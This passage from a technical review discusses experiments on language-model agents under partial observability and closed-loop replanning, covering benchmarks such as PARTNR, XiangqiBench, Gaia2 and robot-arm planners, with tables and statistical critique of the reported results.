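| Model | Partner's activity visible | Success, partial | Success, full | Steps, partial | Steps, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 60.9% | 64.7% | 4,214 | 2,383 |
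| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 58.8% | 62.6% | 4,022 | 2,001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 76.0% | 76.9% | 3,056 | 1,742 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 76.2% | 76.9% | 3,425 | 1,611 |

The larger model's gains in success are under one point and could easily be noise, since each configuration was run only once. The smaller model gained 3.8 points in both comparisons. The standard error of a difference between two of its runs is about 2.2 points, so neither gain is conclusive, but together they make a small real effect plausible.

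Hiding the objects probably lowered the success rate so little because the limits were generous. Each agent could plan up to 50 times and use 20,000 simulator steps, several times what an average attempt needed. As in the three-cupboard kitchen with six actions, agents had time to look everywhere. With a limit of 2,500 steps, many of the slower searches would probably fail, and hiding the objects would lower the success rate more.

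The efficiency gain from full observability depends on the measure. Without pooling, the two Llama 70B agents together called the model about 31 times per task when objects were hidden and 25 times when they were visible. This 18% reduction in calls is smaller than the 43% reduction in steps because one command to explore a room takes a single call but many steps. Full observability therefore reduces waiting time much more than computation.

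The comparison mainly isolates the effect of having to search for objects. The simulator identifies objects and carries out movements without error. The harness lists every object an agent has seen and summarises the list in the prompt, so the model needs little memory of its own. It has to make inferences mostly when its partner moves something out of view.

Full observability did not solve the agents' coordination problems. For the 70B model, the measure of unnecessary object moves fell only from 39.4% to 35.6%, perhaps because two agents that both have a plate's location can both go to fetch it. The agents still have no access to each other's plans. When Szlatincsán and colleagues asked the 70B agents in the fully observable condition to predict their partner's next type of action, the agents were right less than half the time. A partner's plan affects what happens next, so it is part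 of the state under the usual definition, which makes even PARTNR's "full" setting only partially observable.

More information can also make a weak agent worse. Pooling knowledge reduced the 8B model's success from 60.9% to 54.3% and lengthened its attempts to 4,914 steps. The researchers suggest that the model could not tell when its partner was already dealing with a newly listed object. This can't be the whole explanation, because full observability doesn't reveal the partner's activity either, yet it raised the model's success to 64.7%. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, took 25% and 23% fewer steps with pooling, and their success hardly changed. The researchers did not test these two with full observability, but the results suggest that for them, too, knowing more about objects mostly saves time.

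### Exploring mazes in fog

Some models struggle to explore even when the harness preserves everything they have seen. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents in mazes where most of the map is hidden. An agent sees up to three squares around it unless a wall blocks the view, and every square it has seen stays visible. The prompt also includes the agent's earlier positions and moves.

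GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, ran into walls, backtracked unnecessarily and headed for dead ends that were already on its map. Neither more reasoning effort nor adding its earlier reasoning to the prompt helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when the researchers tested it, didn't run into walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. Its reasoning was mostly about its current position, not its past moves.

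The map keeps every revealed square, so the agents did not have to remember the maze's layout. They seem to have had trouble deciding where to explore next and using the history they already had. The researchers suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems and that practice in mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to mazes, but did not test either idea.

The evidence is informal because it comes from initial trials without published scores. An agent exploring an unknown maze sometimes has to backtrack, so deciding whether a detour is redundant requires judgement. Newer models may also do better. The problems were persistent enough that Arghal and colleagues left partial observability for later work and ran their main experiments on mazes without fog.

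### Giving the model a ready-made belief

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) built a language-model agent with the separate state estimator and policy that Kaelbling and colleagues described. Conventional software updates the probability of each hidden state after every observation. GPT-4o then chooses an action from these probabilities alone, without seeing the history, so it doesn't have to remember past observations or calculate the probabilities itself.

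One of their two tests is the tiger problem, with the same rewards and listening accuracy as before. They compared three agents over 40 games each. The first received only the latest observation, the second had GPT-4o keep a written description of its belief, and the third used the software.

| What GPT-4o receives | Games won | Average number of listens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
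| Its own belief in words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Calculated probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

Without the calculated probabilities, GPT-4o opened a door on its first turn in every game, relying on a single reading even though this loses points on average. When given the probabilities, it usually listened again first, taking an average of 1.45 more readings. That is fairly close to a sensible amount, since an agent that starts with one reading and waits until one side leads by two needs about 1.7 more on average. GPT-4o could therefore act reasonably on the probabilities when they were supplied, although it did not keep track of them well by itself.

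The difference in games won is less convincing than the change in behaviour. If we treat the games as independent samples, a gap of 38 to 32 or larger would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers also ran the same software-assisted agent for another 25 games, and it won 21 (84%), close to the 80% won by agents without the software.

The other test simulates a computer network with six nodes, each either vulnerable or secure. The agent can scan nodes, with unreliable results, or try to break into them. The agent that kept its belief in words had the highest average return (7.9), followed by the software-assisted agent (−2.8) and the agent given only the latest observation (−5.4). The confidence intervals overlap so much that this ranking is weak evidence of a real difference. The paper's abstract reports better returns on both tasks, but the results support that only for the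 tiger problem, which has two hidden states.

A more serious gap is that Chattopadhayay and Halder planned but did not run a comparison with an agent that sees its whole history, as most language-model agents do. Their results therefore don't show whether a calculated belief is better than an ordinary record of past observations. The software also requires the probability of each observation in each state. The designer of a small game can supply these probabilities, but nobody has them for most real environments.

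### A grid game with many difficulties at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game that combines limited observation with other problems an agent might meet in practical use. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees a five-by-five window of squares around itself and can spend energy to look further or to reveal squares whose contents are still undecided. The game normally places only two fragments on the map, so the agent has to get the third from an undecided square or from a "rule tile", whose workings it has to discover. When the agent has plenty of energy, a rule tile turns into a fragment half the time, so winning depends partly on luck.

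Several modifiers make the game harder. The window, undecided squares and rule tiles hide part of the state. Noise makes the agent misread some squares, and moves sometimes fail. During play, hazards spread, the "weather" alters how well actions work, and the agent jumps to another part of the map. "Agent drift" changes the agent's own abilities, so its moves may fail more often or looking around may use more energy.

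The main experiment used all of these at once, with 50 games for each model and grid size. The table gives the share of games won, with the average number of steps in those games in brackets.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
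| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

With 50 games, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences between the first four models could be chance. Qwen3 clearly did worse; early on, it spent much of its energy interacting with tiles and rarely looked around first. GPT-5 mini gathered more information at the start than the other models and won in the fewest steps, though not more often.

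The limited window can't be the main reason models fail on the smallest grid. The grid's outer squares are walls, and from any of the four central squares the window covers all 16 inner squares. Yet no model won more than half of these games. On the 10×10 grid, the window covers at most 25 of the 64 inner squares, but distances are also longer, so the lower win rates there may not be due to the limited window alone.

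Grid size also affects how many of the other difficulties an agent meets. Jumps happen every 50 steps and agent drift every 100, but the first four models won on the smallest grid in 23 to 43 steps on average. Many of those wins must have come before the first jump, and most before any drift. Drift could affect long games, including many of the losses, but the main results can't show how much.

To separate the modifiers' effects, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched all of them off and then varied one at a time. They did this for only four models, leaving out Qwen3.

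| Modifier | Setting in the main games | Effect when varied alone |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided squares | up to 20% of squares | GPT-5.2 fell sharply at low to moderate levels; Gemini 3 Pro held up; GPT-5 mini did best at the highest level |
| Misread squares | up to 20% chance per square | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best at moderate levels; Gemini 3 Flash fell at high levels |
| Spreading hazards | active | generally harmful; Gemini 3 Flash fell most, Gemini 3 Pro stayed fairly stable |
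| Jumps | every 50 steps | GPT-5.2 won nearly every game with a jump every 10 steps but did worse at middle frequencies; GPT-5 mini did better with rarer jumps |
| Window size | 5×5 | not varied alone |
| Rule tiles | two per game | not varied alone |
| Failed moves | up to 10% of moves | not varied alone |
| Changing weather | every 25 steps | not varied alone |
| Agent drift | every 100 steps | not varied alone |

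Some of these effects look surprising, such as better play with noisier observations, but each setting had only five games. A model that wins half its games in the long run would win at most one or at least four out of five in about three samples out of eight. With samples this small, one would expect curves to rise and fall several times even if the modifier had no effect. The researchers suggest that moderate noise can help an agent adapt and that jumps give it free exploration. Frequent jumps might well help an agent that would otherwise stay in one corner.

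A statistical model of wins and losses across all the games is inconclusive. More undecided squares were associated with more wins for several of the agents, but the model's predictions were right only about 60% of the time. In the main games, predicting a loss every time would have been right about 63% of the time for the same four agents.

Memory is also hard to judge from this game. The prompt contains the current window, recent actions and a log of notable events, but no map of everything the agent has seen. An agent that walks past the door early on may have no record of it by the time it holds all three fragments. If it then fails to find the door, the model would appear to have poor memory, even though the harness discarded the information. PARTNR and the foggy mazes avoid this problem by preserving what the agent has found. These models fail the grid game at least half the time, but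 the game combines different difficulties, so the results don't show how much of that failure is due to hidden information.

### TravelPlanner with and without research

*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) calls the two modes of TravelPlanner, the 2024 itinerary benchmark, two-stage (with information gathering) and sole-planning (without it). An itinerary passes only if it meets every requirement, including common-sense rules and the traveller's constraints.

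Early scores were close to zero. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, lists GPT-4-Turbo at 0.6% in two-stage mode. GPT-4-Turbo produced an itinerary for 93.1% of the 1,000 test tasks, so few of its failures came from giving no answer. It may have planned from incomplete or incorrect notes, but the final score doesn't distinguish that from poor planning.

Recent systems do far better. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports 91.67% (165 tasks) in two-stage mode and 94.44% (170 tasks) in sole-planning mode on the 180 validation tasks. Having to find the information therefore made this system fail at most a few more tasks.

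Much of the improvement comes from the harness. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the validation tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using software with separate phases for retrieving information, planning, and up to eight rounds of correcting the plan. GPT-4o does poorly with simpler prompting, according to *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, and *DICE* lists OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 at 1.9% on the test tasks in two-stage mode. A high score on TravelPlanner is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself can search or plan well.

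The two modes differ in both loop structure and observability, so a difference in score could come from the missing information, the longer interaction or both. The sole-planning baselines in *IMAGINE* (2025) include ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. Researchers could use ReAct to separate the two causes. Comparing it with a single answer in sole-planning mode would change the loop but not the information. Comparing ReAct's scores across the two modes would come closer to changing only the information.

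Such comparisons also need to use the same system throughout. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, the strongest earlier method in the two-stage comparison scored 85.0%, while DPPM, an earlier method in the sole-planning comparison, scored about 77%. The two methods differ in how well they plan, so the higher two-stage score is not evidence that having to look things up makes planning easier.

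### A hidden pan and the open web

In the three-cupboard kitchen, the designer can list every place the pan might be. An agent can give each one a probability, rule it out by looking, and know when it has checked them all. Each of these steps is harder on the open web, because nobody can list all the pages an agent might find, the pages change, and some contain false information. An agent looking for the cheapest flight can find a good price but can never be certain that no other site has a better one, so deciding when to stop is a much larger part of the task than in the kitchen.

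The "partially observable" label covers both cases because it means only that something is missing from the observation. It doesn't specify how many possibilities there are for the hidden part, whether the agent can uncover it, how much effort looking takes, or whether the hidden part can change in the meantime.

The difference also limits which methods an agent can use. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) models ALFWorld's household tasks, a simulated shopping site and a set of science tasks all as POMDPs. Its agent represents its belief as a knowledge graph, a collection of short facts such as where each object is, and deletes outdated facts. Unlike the tiger software, the graph doesn't require a list of possible states with a probability for each, so it suits environments where such a list would be impossible. To plan ahead, the agent uses the language model's general knowledge to guess what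 it would observe next. This makes the method more widely usable, but the guesses aren't guaranteed to be well calibrated.

### What a fully observable test isolates

An agent that sees the whole state doesn't need to explore, update beliefs about hidden facts, or remember earlier observations to choose its next move. It still has to read the state correctly and work out what to do. In a fully visible maze, a search algorithm can also calculate the best moves from every square, so researchers can score each of the agent's choices against them.

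Arghal and colleagues used this standard to test GPT-OSS-20B on mazes of several sizes and densities. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Fog can't have caused these errors, which suggests that some of the model's trouble in foggy mazes came from poor route-finding.

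A model given a complete observation may still not take in the whole state. The researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and the reconstructions were often blurry or wrong. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal in the reconstructed maze, so some of its errors may come from misreading the maze rather than from choosing a bad route. The share of errors caused by misreading is probably lower than 57.9%, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, and a mistaken move can therefore be optimal in a faulty reconstruction by chance.

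## Experiments in which agents plan once or replan

An agent that misreads a maze can still reach the exit if it notices the mistake and changes course. Researchers measure how much such corrections help by giving agents the same tasks with and without feedback on how the plan is going. An early experiment of this kind with language models used real robots.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) had a language model plan for a robot arm whose tasks were to finish a stack of blocks and to sort fruit from bottles. They added random errors of a few millimetres to the arm's movements so that some actions would fail. In the open-loop version, software listed the objects on the table once, at the start. The other versions gave the model feedback after each action.

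| Feedback during the task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Updated list of objects | 45% |
| Whether the last action succeeded | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

The two kinds of feedback solved different problems. Updated object lists let the model add objects to its plan that had been out of sight at the start, and failure reports prompted it to try again when the arm had missed. Each task had only ten runs per version, but a rise from 20% to 90% is too large to attribute to chance. Even an ideal planner would need feedback here, because part of the state is hidden and actions are unreliable.

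A second experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen and compared planning with feedback to SayCan, an earlier system whose language model received no information about whether an action had worked. When people interfered to make actions fail, SayCan completed 12.5% of simple handling tasks and none of the tasks that involved drawers or moving around the kitchen. With both kinds of feedback, the robot completed 33% to 75% of tasks, depending on the type. People supplied the lists of objects in the kitchen, so these 2022 results show the effect of accurate feedback but don't test whether the robot could have identified the objects itself.

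The content of the feedback also mattered. In simulated versions of the block tasks, a model told whether its last action had succeeded completed 43% of attempts on average. A model instead given a list of the subgoals already achieved completed 51%, but it also reasoned in writing before acting, which may account for some of the difference.

### Replanning in a scene where nothing else moves

When the start is known and every action has one result, feedback can only help an agent correct its own errors. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this case in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*. A robot arm had to move objects on a table that nobody touched. The language model received two images and the exact position of each object, and returned a list of "pick" and "place" actions with coordinates. Separate software turned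 these into arm movements and rejected any that would cause a collision.

The robot worked in four environments. In the first two, it packed coloured boxes or household objects into a basket. In the third, it put fruit on a plate and everything else in the basket. In the fourth, it chose ingredients for a fruit salad from hints such as a dislike of sour fruit. All four had rules about order. For example, the robot could not place the black box immediately before or after the cyan one. Three vision-language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick) each attempted each environment from 50 random starts.

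The closed-loop planner began with the open-loop planner's plan and could write one new plan if an action failed. It put every object in the right place more often in all 12 combinations, and seven of the gains were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.7%. This is in percentage points, since the average in their tables rose from about 42.0% to 63.7%. A gain in every combination is unsurprising, because the planner replaced its first plan only when an action failed. The size of the gain shows that, in scenes this simple, the models' first plans contained many placement errors that they could correct after a failed action.

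Replanning did not clearly help the models follow the rules about order. The share of final plans that obeyed every rule rose in one combination, fell in three and stayed the same in the rest, and none of these changes was significant. On the fruit-sorting task, replanning raised the share of trials in which GPT-4.1-mini put all the objects in the right places from 68.8% to 95.6%, but its task completion rate, which also requires obeying the rules, rose only from 8.3% to 8.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models having only one chance to replan. The kind of feedback probably mattered too, because a collision makes an action fail and triggers a new plan, whereas placing an orange straight after a lemon breaks a rule without making any action fail.

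The researchers then varied the replanning interval, which they call the control horizon. The averages below cover all 12 combinations.

| Planner | Average task completion |
|---|---|
| Open-loop | 25% |
| Replans after a failure, or after a full task's worth of actions | 40% |
| Also replans halfway | 50% |
| Also replans every two actions | 55% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter interval is not always better. Replanning every two actions, the shortest interval, gave the highest task completion in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the difference was significant in only two. That count appears to come from comparing the shortest interval with the runner-up, which was usually the middle one. When the same test is applied to the published rates for the shortest and longest intervals, the shortest is significantly better in seven combinations and significantly worse in one. The evidence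 for frequent replanning is therefore stronger than the paper's conclusion suggests.

Replanning frequency itself may not have caused the gains, because planners with shorter intervals could also write more plans. In a 14-action task, the planner with the longest interval could write two plans and the one with the shortest could write 14. An agent that had used its second plan could not recover from another collision. Separating the two effects would require giving every planner the same number of plans.

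Replanning can also do harm, as the one significant loss shows. Llama-4-Maverick completed 80% of the box-packing trials with the longest interval between replans, 66% with the middle one and 31% with the shortest. Its plans still obeyed the ordering rules, but its placements got worse. Each new plan gave the model another chance to choose bad coordinates, including for boxes that the old plan would have placed correctly.

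Supplying the previous plan made a larger difference than changing the interval. Wang and colleagues compared results with and without the previous plan 24 times, using two intervals for each combination, and the previous plan raised task completion in 21 of the comparisons. Their average improvement of 28.2% is again in percentage points and covers only those 21. Over all 24, the gain is about 24 points, from 28.6% to 52.6%.

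Removing the previous plan in this test also removed the record of which actions had succeeded or failed. Without them, the model could see where the objects were but not which one the robot had placed last, and some of the rules depend on that. The order of past placements is part of the state in the usual sense, so removing the plan made a fully observable task partially observable. The drop in performance therefore reflects missing information as well as the effect of planning from scratch. Models that saw their old plan also tended to stick to it, introducing fewer new rule violations but being less likely to correct existing ones.

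### Feedback that models could not use

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, offers a similar test. The whole board is visible and every push has one result, so a perfect player could work out the full solution before moving. *MageBench* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested image-reading models on the puzzle in two settings. In one, the model saw the starting board and wrote down all its moves. In the other, it saw a new image after each move. A second task was to write the code for a web page from a description and screenshots, either in one go or with a chance to see the result and revise it.

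The table shows the three strongest commercial models of 2024 and a group of PhD candidates. The web score measures how closely the page matches the original, and the Sokoban score is based on the best position reached in each attempt.

| | Web page, planned once | Web page, revised | Sokoban, planned once | Sokoban, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.1 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
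| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.8 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 35.5 | 46.1 | 53.0 |
| People | 68.7 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 96.9 |

People improved by 26 points on the web task and 13 on Sokoban, so the feedback was useful to anyone who could interpret it. Gemini and GPT-4o improved at Sokoban, but on the web task Gemini's score fell and GPT-4o's rose by only about one point, which is within the margin of error. Claude did not improve on either task. Even the best model scored only slightly higher in Sokoban than random moves, which scored 46.6. Several weaker models roughly doubled their web scores when they could revise, but still scored below 20.

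Longer interaction also led to more repetition. InternVL2, an open model, got stuck repeating the same output in 5% of its Sokoban attempts when it planned all its moves at once, and in 80% when it played step by step. A closed loop gives an agent more chances to correct itself, but it also requires the agent to act sensibly many times in a row.

These models are now obsolete, but the contrast with the robot arm may still be useful because the robot's planner received a written list of failed actions, while the models in *MageBench* mostly had to find the problem in a picture. The tasks and models differ too, so the comparison can't show how much the form of the feedback mattered.

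### Whether agents follow the plans they write

Many agents write a plan, keep it in the prompt, and then choose actions one at a time using ReAct, without treating the plan as fixed or formally revising it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, checked how often such agents do what they planned. They ran three open models on ALFWorld, Mind2Web, WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and used a program to compare each plan with the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan if every step the program could check occurred in the planned order, even with other actions in between.

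By this measure, agents followed their plans in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, 12% to 25% on SWE-bench and 42% to 68% on WebArena, depending on the model. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time would produce almost the same figures, so this decline needs no special explanation. The other two models' rates fell more steeply, to 10% and 5% for six or seven steps.

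These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only weakly (kappa 0.35), and the program agreed with them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). An agent can also be right to abandon its plan, for example when it planned to take a mug from the countertop and finds no mug there. A low rate of plan-following therefore shows that a written plan is poor evidence of what an agent will do, but it doesn't show that the agent is acting badly.

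Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that each force an agent to follow one kind of plan. One carries out a fixed list of steps, and another revises the rest of the list after each step. The table gives the share of tasks completed with each harness.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4, fixed / revised | Qwen3.6-35B, fixed / revised | Gemma-4-26B, fixed / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6% / 63.3% | 55.0% / 66.2% | 51.5% / 55.0% |
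| Mind2Web | 4.8% / 5.3% | 3.6% / 3.2% | 14.7% / 11.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2% / 39.5% | 30.3% / 23.9% | 24.7% / 17.0% |
| WebArena | 37.2% / 38.9% | 36.4% / 31.5% | 29.0% / 36.4% |

ALFWorld was the only benchmark where revising the plan helped all three models. This fits the theory, because the agent doesn't know where objects are until it looks. Mind2Web replays recordings, so revising a plan there can't repair the agent's own mistakes. Revising should help on SWE-bench, since an agent learns about a fault by reading files and running tests, but two of the models did worse when they revised. They may have replaced adequate plans with worse ones, as Llama-4-Maverick seems to have done with its boxes.

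The fixed plans were probably not strictly open-loop. Their steps were phrases such as "take mug from countertop", which do not specify which of several countertops to visit. A success rate above 50% in rooms with hidden objects suggests that the agent used what it saw to fill in such details.

On ALFWorld, ReAct agents, which observe the environment after every action, completed 44.0%, 53.5% and 11.2% of tasks without a written plan, less than the same models achieved with the fixed-plan harness. Adding a plan to the prompt raised these figures by at most about four points. Gemma-4-26B completed 11.2% of tasks using ReAct without a written plan and 51.5% with a fixed plan. This difference is larger than any gain from replanning in the table, so the harness can matter more than whether the agent revises its plan.

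In the paper's most striking result, DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld rose from 48.0% with a plan in the prompt to 91.8% with a harness that wrote up to four plans, tried each from a fresh start and had a model choose the best attempt. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since ReAct with three attempts and the same judge still scored 12 to 38 points lower than this harness on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The method needs an environment that can return to its starting state, such as a simulated kitchen, so it doesn't suit tasks with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

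### An opponent that replies

In a game, an opponent's decisions also change the state. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces *XiangqiBench*, which uses 119 Chinese chess endgames in which one side, Red, can force checkmate. A language-model agent plays Red against Pikafish, a strong chess program. Red needs between two and six moves to win, usually five. In 106 of the positions, Black could force a win if it were Black's turn, so one slow move can lose Red the game. Twelve models played each position three times under each of two observation settings, for a total of 8,568 games.

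Red knows the rules and, in the setting called "sighted", sees the board after every move, so the only uncertainty is how Black will reply. In one position both of Black's replies are forced, so a fixed sequence of three moves always wins. In one game, Qwen 3.7 Max worked out the whole line before its first move and then played it exactly. In most positions, Red needs either a plan that branches on Black's reply or to replan after seeing it.

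Models won 4.2% of sighted games. They played the chess program's preferred first move in 26.1% of games and won 13.9% of those, compared with 0.8% of the games they began with a different move. Models therefore rarely won without the preferred first move, and usually failed to win even with it. Wins became rarer as the required sequence grew longer, falling from 11.1% for sequences of five moves, counting both sides, to 1.8% for sequences of eleven.

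Testing only first moves would also have been a poor way to compare the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 found the preferred move in 45.1% and 42.9% of games, but Gemini won 22.1% of its games and GPT-5.5 only 9.0%. Recorded benchmarks have the same problem, and here differences in rules, positions or agents cannot explain it, because both measures use the same ones. Even Gemini was unreliable, winning at least one game from 46 of the positions but all three from only seven.

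Agents could try out moves on a copy of the board, but they had to supply Black's replies themselves. In 1,677 cases, an agent tested a legal line and then played the first move of that line. Black's actual reply differed from the agent's prediction in 49.3% of these cases. The practice board still seems to have helped. On positions that GPT-5.5 had won before, its win rate fell from 39.7% to 25.4% without the practice board. Gemini's fell from 48.3% to 33.3%, although that drop could be due to chance.

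The quality of the opponent also affects the scores. Pikafish could not load two of the 119 positions, so a simpler program played Black there. Those two positions account for 39 of the 178 sighted wins. Without them, the average win rate would be about 3.3% instead of 4.2%. Because of a software fault, agents also received a message after every move that neither side was in check, even when one was. Correct feedback might have led to better play.

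#### Hiding the board

In the second setting, called "restricted observation", agents saw the board once and then received only a report of each move. They also lost the tools for testing moves and viewing the board. The average win rate fell from 4.2% to 1.8%. The starting position and the list of moves determine where every piece is, so an ideal player would do just as well in this setting. The drop therefore seems to measure how well models keep track of a game in memory.

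Much of it came instead from contradictory instructions in the restricted setting, which described the normal opening position of Chinese chess although the first message showed an endgame. Of the illegal moves agents attempted on their first turn, 70.5% would have been legal in the normal opening position. Chai and colleagues then ran a follow-up with consistent instructions and correct information about check, using positions that Gemini and GPT-5.5 had each won at least once.

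| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins | GPT-5.5 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up: board after every move, with tools | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Follow-up: board shown once, no tools | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original restricted setting, same positions | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Hiding the board and removing the tools lowered Gemini's score by 6.7 points and GPT-5.5's by 1.6 points, and both differences could be due to chance. In the original restricted setting, they scored a further 22 and 29 points lower, respectively. For these two models, most of the drop came from the setting as a whole, including its instructions and feedback, rather than from the missing board.

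The follow-up was small, with about 60 games per model in each condition, and some of its results are odd. Removing only the tools lowered both models' scores more than removing the tools and the board together. The follow-up also left out the weaker models, which may really lose track of the pieces. Even so, it suggests that when an experiment hides part of the state and changes the instructions at the same time, the difference in scores can't be attributed to observability.

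### When the world does not wait

*ARE* (2025) introduced *Gaia2*, a benchmark of 1,120 assistant tasks, and describes the platform it runs on. The tasks take place in a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, shopping and taxis. Events can occur regardless of what the agent does, including while it is thinking. One task asks the agent to message several colleagues to find out who is ordering a cab, and to order it itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. In another, a friend may suggest a different time for a meeting after the agent has put it in the calendar.

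*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated clock run while a model writes its answer, so long reasoning can make an agent miss a deadline. Froger, Andrews and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, on ordinary tasks that require a series of changes and on tasks that depend on time.

| Reasoning effort | Ordinary tasks completed | Time-dependent tasks completed |
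|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

With more reasoning, success more than doubled on the ordinary tasks but fell to zero on the time-dependent ones. To check whether delay was the cause, Froger and colleagues reran the time-dependent tasks in an "instant" mode, in which the model's answers took no simulated time. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. The tasks and tools were the same in both modes, so the differences are a fairly clean measure of how much thinking time reduced success.

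Both models still failed most of the tasks in instant mode, so delay was not the only difficulty. Some tasks require several actions within a short period, and the harness allows only one at a time. The harness also selects which events to report. It delivers notifications just before each call to the model, so an agent in the middle of a long answer isn't notified of a colleague's reply until it finishes. The models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, but the trade-off applies to any model that takes longer to answer when it reasons more.

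Planning theory can represent the time an agent spends thinking by including the clock in the state and treating thinking as an action with a duration. Neither step changes any of a benchmark's five labels. For example, both modes of *Gaia2* are closed-loop and partially observable, although GPT-5 fails every time-dependent task in one mode and completes a third of them in the other.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a customer-service agent and a simulated customer tools to act on the same environment. In its telecom tasks, the agent might need the customer to change a phone setting that the agent can't access. It has to explain what to do, wait for the customer to do it, and work out from the reply whether it worked. The standard model for such situations is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several parties act on a shared state and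 each receives its own observations.

Barres and colleagues compared this arrangement with a version that has no customer, to separate errors of reasoning from errors of communication. Agents performed significantly worse when the customer was present. An agent can therefore know how to fix a fault and still fail to guide someone else through it. The benchmark's airline and retail tasks also test communication. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an attempt passes only if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything required.

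### What "closed-loop" leaves open

Researchers use "closed-loop" for all these arrangements. Wang and colleagues call a planner closed-loop if it writes at least one new plan using updated information, while Cao and colleagues call a task closed-loop if it requires multiple interactions. Neither definition specifies how often feedback comes, what it contains or whether time passes while the agent decides.

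| Task | When feedback comes | What it contains | What else can change the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a kitchen | after each action | objects present, success or failure | people who interfere |
| Placing objects on a table | after a failure or a set number of actions | positions, images, status of earlier actions | nothing |
| Sokoban | after each move | an image of the board | nothing |
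| Chinese chess, sighted | after each move | the board and the legal moves | the opponent, in turn |
| Phone assistant | between calls to the model | tool results and selected notifications | scheduled events, even while the model is thinking |
| Customer service | during the conversation and after tool calls | messages and tool results | the customer |

In the tabletop environment, the only things that go wrong are the model's own mistakes, so a gain from closing the loop measures how well the model repairs them. In the kitchen, people also interfere, so the gain includes the value of learning about events that no plan could have predicted. Anyone comparing two closed-loop scores therefore needs to know how often each agent replans, what feedback it receives and how each benchmark treats time.

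## Experiments that compare text with images

The models that failed to improve with feedback in *MageBench* may have missed the mistake in the picture, or they may have found it but been unable to plan a repair. Researchers usually try to distinguish these two explanations by giving a model the same task as text and as an image. With an image, the agent has to recognise the objects and work out where they are before it can plan. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026) describes recovering the state from pixels and then planning from it as two successive bottlenecks. Agents that operate computers often face a third, because they have to return the exact coordinates to click.

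### One screen in several forms

*OSWorld* (2024), which introduced the live desktop benchmark, describes three basic ways to present a screen, such as a photo editor dialog with a Save button. A fourth condition combines the first two.

| Input | What the agent receives about the button | What it must do to click |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | pixels | recognise the button and estimate its coordinates |
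| Accessibility tree | a row of text with its type, name, text, position and size | find the row and calculate the button's centre |
| Numbered screenshot | pixels in a box marked, say, 14, and a row with its type, name and text | answer "14" |

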